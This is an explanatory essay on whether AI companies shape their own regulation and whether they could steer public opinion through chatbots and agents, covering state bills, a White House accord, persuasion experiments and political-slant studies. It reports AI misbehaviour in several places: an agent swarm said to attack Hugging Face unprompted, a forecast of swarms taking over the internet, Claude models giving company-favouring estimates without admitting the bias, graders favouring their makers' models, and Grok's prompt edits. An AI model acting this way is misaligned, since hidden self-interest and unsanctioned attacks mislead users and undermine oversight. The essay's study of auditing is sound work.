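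The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. Certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient, although the attorney general could have withdrawn their approval. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

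| Bill | What legislators removed or weakened | What they added | Role of company-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A new agency and some power to sue before harm | A lighter standard of care | Companies write safety plans but must also take reasonable care |
| SB 53 | Independent audits | A revenue threshold | Companies write the frameworks that the state enforces |
| RAISE Act | A ban on releasing dangerous models, and high fines | A state oversight office | Similar to SB 53 |
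| SB 813 (not passed in 2025) | No final version | No final version | Private certifiers apply standards that the state approves |

Both enacted laws therefore lost their strongest independent checks before they took effect, and both states now depend on the companies to decide what counts as careful development. This doesn't prove that the companies captured the laws. Legislators often give up provisions to win a governor's signature, and a modest law can be a sensible start when nobody knows how to measure a risk well.

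### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Karp attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

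Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical threats.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

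The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't create a government auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress later passes such laws, the companies will have written much of the detail.

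The board committees would be less independent at Meta and SpaceX, where one founder could replace their members, than at Anthropic, where the trust elects most directors.

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm earning that much from one customer has a reason to avoid losing that customer. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but US law sets those auditors' duties, and since 2002 a separate board has inspected their work. The accord includes no equivalent for AI evaluators.

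The White House could have turned the same four layers into a bill, or asked Congress to fund public inspectors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House instead endorsed a light approach while calls for regulation were growing, and that Trump himself called this "self-policing". Any company that dislikes regulation is better off with a public promise than a law, because it can withdraw the promise.

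### Pacing the frontier

Seventeen days before the accord, Amodei had asked for something more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because since roughly the summer AI had been helping to build its successors much faster, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast.

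His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators check its safety practices, with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.

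Companies need an agreement because of what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, and each ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
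| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

To the companies involved, a safety agreement can look economically identical to a cartel that restricts production to keep prices high. But the cartel harms customers, while the safety agreement could benefit the public by making a disaster less likely. An agreement to slow AI could have both effects, reducing danger while sparing the leading companies some of the cost of competing.

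American competition law is therefore an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The problem was known before Amodei's essay. The proposal *Coordinated Pausing* had described four ways for developers to stop when tests found dangerous capabilities, from purely voluntary pauses to a legal duty. A legal duty largely avoids the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

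Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which quotes him, adds that start-ups would find audits harder to afford. If Accenture's fee is as reported, it comes to $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

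Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with less revenue, lower training costs or less capable models. SB 53 is one such law. But an exemption protects a start-up only until it becomes a serious competitor, which is when an established company has most reason to want it held back.

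Sacks also said that METR, the research group Amodei suggested as an evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but its critics reply that some of its funding comes from donors with ties to Anthropic. These claims come from opponents of regulation, and personal ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong. But few people outside the companies understand frontier models, and many of them know one another, so any evaluator will face similar questions. A public body could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators.

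Amodei answered some of the criticism in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He proposed laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would let states pass stricter laws in many areas. He also said companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the AI rules. Townhall had complained in September that his first essay did not mention liability.

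The proposal that would burden Anthropic most may be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. It would most restrict whichever company had just moved ahead, and would give its rivals time to catch up. One would expect a market leader seeking protection to want the opposite.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is testing its own 14-day waiting period, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on those practices could be written in good faith, apply equally to everyone and still leave the public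 poorly protected.

### Protocols for agents

Companies also write technical standards that may never come before a legislature. An AI agent that books a flight or searches a company's files needs a common way to learn which tools a service offers, send it a request and receive the result. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and other large developers followed.

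Whoever controls a widely used protocol can influence how agents identify themselves, which permissions they request and what records they leave. A company could use that control to favour its own products. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also supported it. The new foundation's governing board decides on budgets and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its own protocol for communication between agents.

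These arrangements make it harder for any one company to exclude its competitors, and anyone can use the protocols for free. But large companies have the most money and engineers to contribute, and the people whose records an agent reads have no seat on the board. This imbalance matters more if governments later regulate agents, because officials who want agents to identify themselves will probably start with a protocol that thousands of services already use.

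Some laws already draw on outside standards. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Engineers can often write better technical rules than legislators. But a committee that decides what counts as an adequate test is also deciding how much risk the public should accept, and it may treat that choice as a technical detail.

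### Telling capture from expertise

The companies don't act as a single lobby. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt". Andreessen's firm and other investors supported the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI president Brockman and Anthropic then funded opposing sides in the midterms. After Bores's defeat, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected.

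*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens could also try to influence a regulator. These points are a good reason not to assume that every strict rule serves Anthropic. They are less reassuring about weak rules, which can benefit several AI companies even when they disagree on other issues.

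That a company proposed a rule is therefore only weak evidence of capture, since the company may know something that legislators don't. A better test would compare the company's request with the advice of experts who have the same information and nothing to gain. If the experts would have recommended the same change, the company probably contributed expertise. Capture is the better explanation if the experts advised against the change, the change saved the company money or hurt its competitors, and officials adopted it without giving a reason that others could check.

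Removing audits from SB 53 meets part of this test. Newsom's own advisers had favoured independent assessment, and developers would have had to pay for the audits. But there is no evidence that a company obtained the change, and Wiener may have dropped the audits simply to avoid another veto. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 are harder to classify, because removing the agency reduced supervision of every competitor as well as Anthropic, and independent experts disagreed about the bill.

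Applying the test to more technical rules, such as how long a government needs to examine a model, requires experts who have worked with the newest models and don't depend on the companies for access or income. There are few such people, and under the White House accord the companies choose which of them get access.

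## Can a company steer the public through its models and agents?

A company that wants more favourable rules can lobby legislators or pay for campaign advertisements. An AI company can also reach voters through its own products, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

The fear that a company will steer the public through its models and agents rests on three claims: that models can change people's minds, that their makers choose their slant, and that a company could deliberately use both on a large scale. Large experiments support the first claim. On the second, researchers have found plenty of slant in models but much less evidence that anyone chose it. The evidence on the third comes mostly from a few clumsy episodes at one company, which show that deliberate steering is possible but not how well it would work.

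### Persuasion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved them by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points.

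The study also tested where this persuasiveness comes from, which affects who would control it. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training, but not in size, were 3.5 points apart. Developers control this later training, which gives them an advantage, but others can catch up. The researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o.

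The best strategy was to supply many facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, three of them on ten British policy questions, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the questions, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

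| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, so a persuader could gain by making more claims without checking them.

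In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the earlier study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

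### Why the effect may shrink in ordinary use

The researchers paid participants, and the typical policy conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about a subject such as tax policy for that long. The number of claims predicted the size of the effect, and someone who reads one sentence of an answer and closes the app encounters far fewer claims.

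Participants also heard from only one persuader before answering, whereas during an election campaign people hear replies from the other side, their families and journalists. And the models argued openly for a position. A company that wanted to hide its steering would have to be more restrained, perhaps by leaving out one argument or describing one candidate a little more warmly, and these experiments don't measure how well that would work.

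A change of opinion may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

Repetition could increase a model's influence. Study participants typically had one conversation about an issue, while a regular user might have hundreds over a year. Nobody yet knows whether small effects would add up or whether users would stop paying attention.

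### How models lean

A model's measured political slant depends on how researchers test it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. All the models fell in a narrow range left of the parliament's centre. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. One refused almost every time, and the other eight mostly agreed best with centrist parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

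Studies using other methods also find that models lean left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with those of real parties and found that the models were left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-wing conservative parties. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models scored left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones.

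If companies or their governments had chosen this slant, it would probably vary by maker. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that it did in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Chinese models writing in Chinese were much less favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians than American models writing in English. But the two groups differed in language as well as maker, so the texts available in each language could explain part of the gap.

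Barmettler found no difference between models from different countries. Both results could be right, because the Chinese government has strong views about Hong Kong and probably few about a Swiss minimum wage. A maker's influence may show up only on subjects the maker or its government cares about.

Some model biases are hard to explain as deliberate. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. An American company pursuing the national interest would presumably want the opposite. The differences were also small. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

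Refusals could still matter politically. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that some models would carry out a task for one country in a conflict and refuse the same task for its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could influence a debate by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the model.

Models can also favour the company that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their responses often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Many of the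 biases were small, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed their tests mainly on Claude.

If Claude favours Anthropic, Anthropic may never have trained it to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that when researchers assigned models an identity, the models preferred the company that went with it, even when both the model and the company were fictitious. A model may become biased just from information about who made it. But a biased estimate does the same harm to someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares, whether or not anyone intended the bias.

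### Who writes a model's values

Companies choose some of their models' values openly. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. Both describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, including when instructions conflict. To train a model to follow such a document, a company can have the model write several answers, have people or another model judge which one fits the document best, and train the model to produce more answers like it. The trained model's behaviour may not match the document exactly.

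Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic says its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 applies the rule about concentrating power even to requests from Anthropic. It also tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice, apart from any harm that Claude's own conduct might do to the company. Because this rule is public, outsiders can point out that the bias Betley and colleagues found breaks it.

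Publishing the document doesn't give outsiders a vote on it, however. Each company's staff write it and can change it without a legislature's approval. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, but Anthropic used the result to train an experimental model and did not adopt it as Claude's constitution. The wording of the companies' documents also leaves much to interpretation. During a disputed election, people will disagree about which side is seizing power "illegitimately", and a company's view could shape millions of conversations.

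A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, and users normally don't see it. An edit can take effect within minutes.

### Grok in 2025

In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

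At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt for the version of xAI's Grok that answers users on X. When a user asked about a baseball player's salary, Grok replied by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

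xAI then said that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. An employee had made it, as Arab News reported, and had got around the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter checks and published Grok's prompts, which The Decoder (2025) found on the code-sharing site GitHub.

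Outsiders can't confirm that the change was unauthorised, but even by xAI's account, one person was able to alter the political answers Grok gave everyone on X.

In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. That month users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said this happened because the model identified itself as xAI's and aligned its answers with the company. If that explanation is right, Grok favoured its owner's views without being instructed to.

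People noticed the May edit because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. If the edit had affected only conversations already about South Africa, and made the answers slightly more sympathetic to one side, no single reply would have looked strange.

Suppose a chatbot used to favour one side in 50% of its answers on some topic, and after an edit it does so in 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need this many answers from before the edit and as many again from after it:

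7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The figure 7.84 follows from the two chosen error rates. No ordinary user will collect 19,600 answers, but an auditor could do it fairly cheaply with a computer program. The auditor would need to know which topic to test and to have saved answers from before the change.

The auditor would also have to test the product the public uses. Barmettler and PowerBench both sent questions directly to models, with their own system prompts. Their methods could detect a slant that came from training, but would have missed an edit like xAI's, which existed only in the prompt on X. Publishing prompts helps expose such edits if the published version is the one in use, but it doesn't reveal anything hidden in the training, such as a secret loyalty.

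### Agents that choose for their users

An agent can steer people without changing their minds. If a user asks for a hotel and the agent offers three out of 300, the user may never learn about the others. The same is true of an agent that picks which news stories to summarise each morning.

If agents lock users in, as von Thun expects, this steering may be hard to escape. Within a few months in 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all released personal agents, joining Google and Microsoft. Someone who switches to a competitor has to reconnect their email, calendar, bank and social media accounts and wait for the new agent to learn what the old one knew. The more reluctant users are to do that, the worse a company can treat them before they leave.

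Von Thun expects some companies to use this position to charge sellers high commissions and impose unfair terms. An agent's maker could also partner with particular brands, making it hard for users to tell whether a recommendation served them or the maker. He adds that agents give companies access to very sensitive data, and cites a former Meta security chief who called the company's Muse agent an "insane" privacy risk.

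These are mostly predictions, and von Thun accepts that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to emerge. But Betley and colleagues found a small example of the favouritism he fears. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but carried the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. However, grading text is very different from choosing a hotel or a newspaper, and the experiment doesn't show that either company wanted this result.

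In a report that von Thun co-wrote, the Open Markets Institute proposes four remedies. Competition authorities would stop large technology companies from giving their own agents privileged treatment. Companies would have to make their services work together so that users could switch easily. The law would ban invasive surveillance, and agents would have to act in their users' interests instead of their owners'.

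Making it easier to switch companies addresses lock-in most directly, but it means moving sensitive data between them, which creates a privacy risk. An individual would find it hard to enforce the duty to serve users, because nobody sees what an unbiased agent would have recommended. A regulator could test for bias by swapping the names of two sellers and checking whether the agent's choice changed, much as Betley and colleagues did with models.

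### A worked example: a close election

In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose that a company had secretly tilted a popular chatbot towards one candidate in an election of that size. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so:

change in margin = 2 × voters × share who use the chatbot weekly × share of those users who see political answers × net share of those who switch

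The table shows a hypothetical case in which 40% of voters use the chatbot every week and the tilt makes a net 1% of those who see its political answers switch their vote. Nobody has measured either figure for a real election, and the 1% can't be inferred from the persuasion experiments, which mostly measured opinions about policy. The share who see political answers is even less certain, so the table includes two values for it.

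| | 10% of users see political answers | 50% of users see political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Voters who switch | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Change in margin | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who would have to switch to overturn 11,779 votes | 2.9% | 0.6% |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases, but the company changes the result only in the second, where the chatbot reaches more people. Reach therefore matters as much as persuasiveness. A personal agent could make the second case more likely by showing political news to people who would never have asked a chatbot about it.

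Several things could make the effect smaller. If half the people the chatbot reached ignored it on politics because they distrusted it, the 20,000 votes would fall to 10,000, less than Biden's margin. The people who ask most about politics may also have made up their minds already, and many users live where the election isn't close. A tilt that ended months before the vote would lose most of its effect, though a company could avoid that by waiting until the final weeks.

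Competing models would help too, but only if they didn't share the same slant. If a rival chatbot with half the audience leaned just as strongly towards the other candidate, it would cancel half of the gain. However, the leading models in Barmettler's questionnaire agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did.
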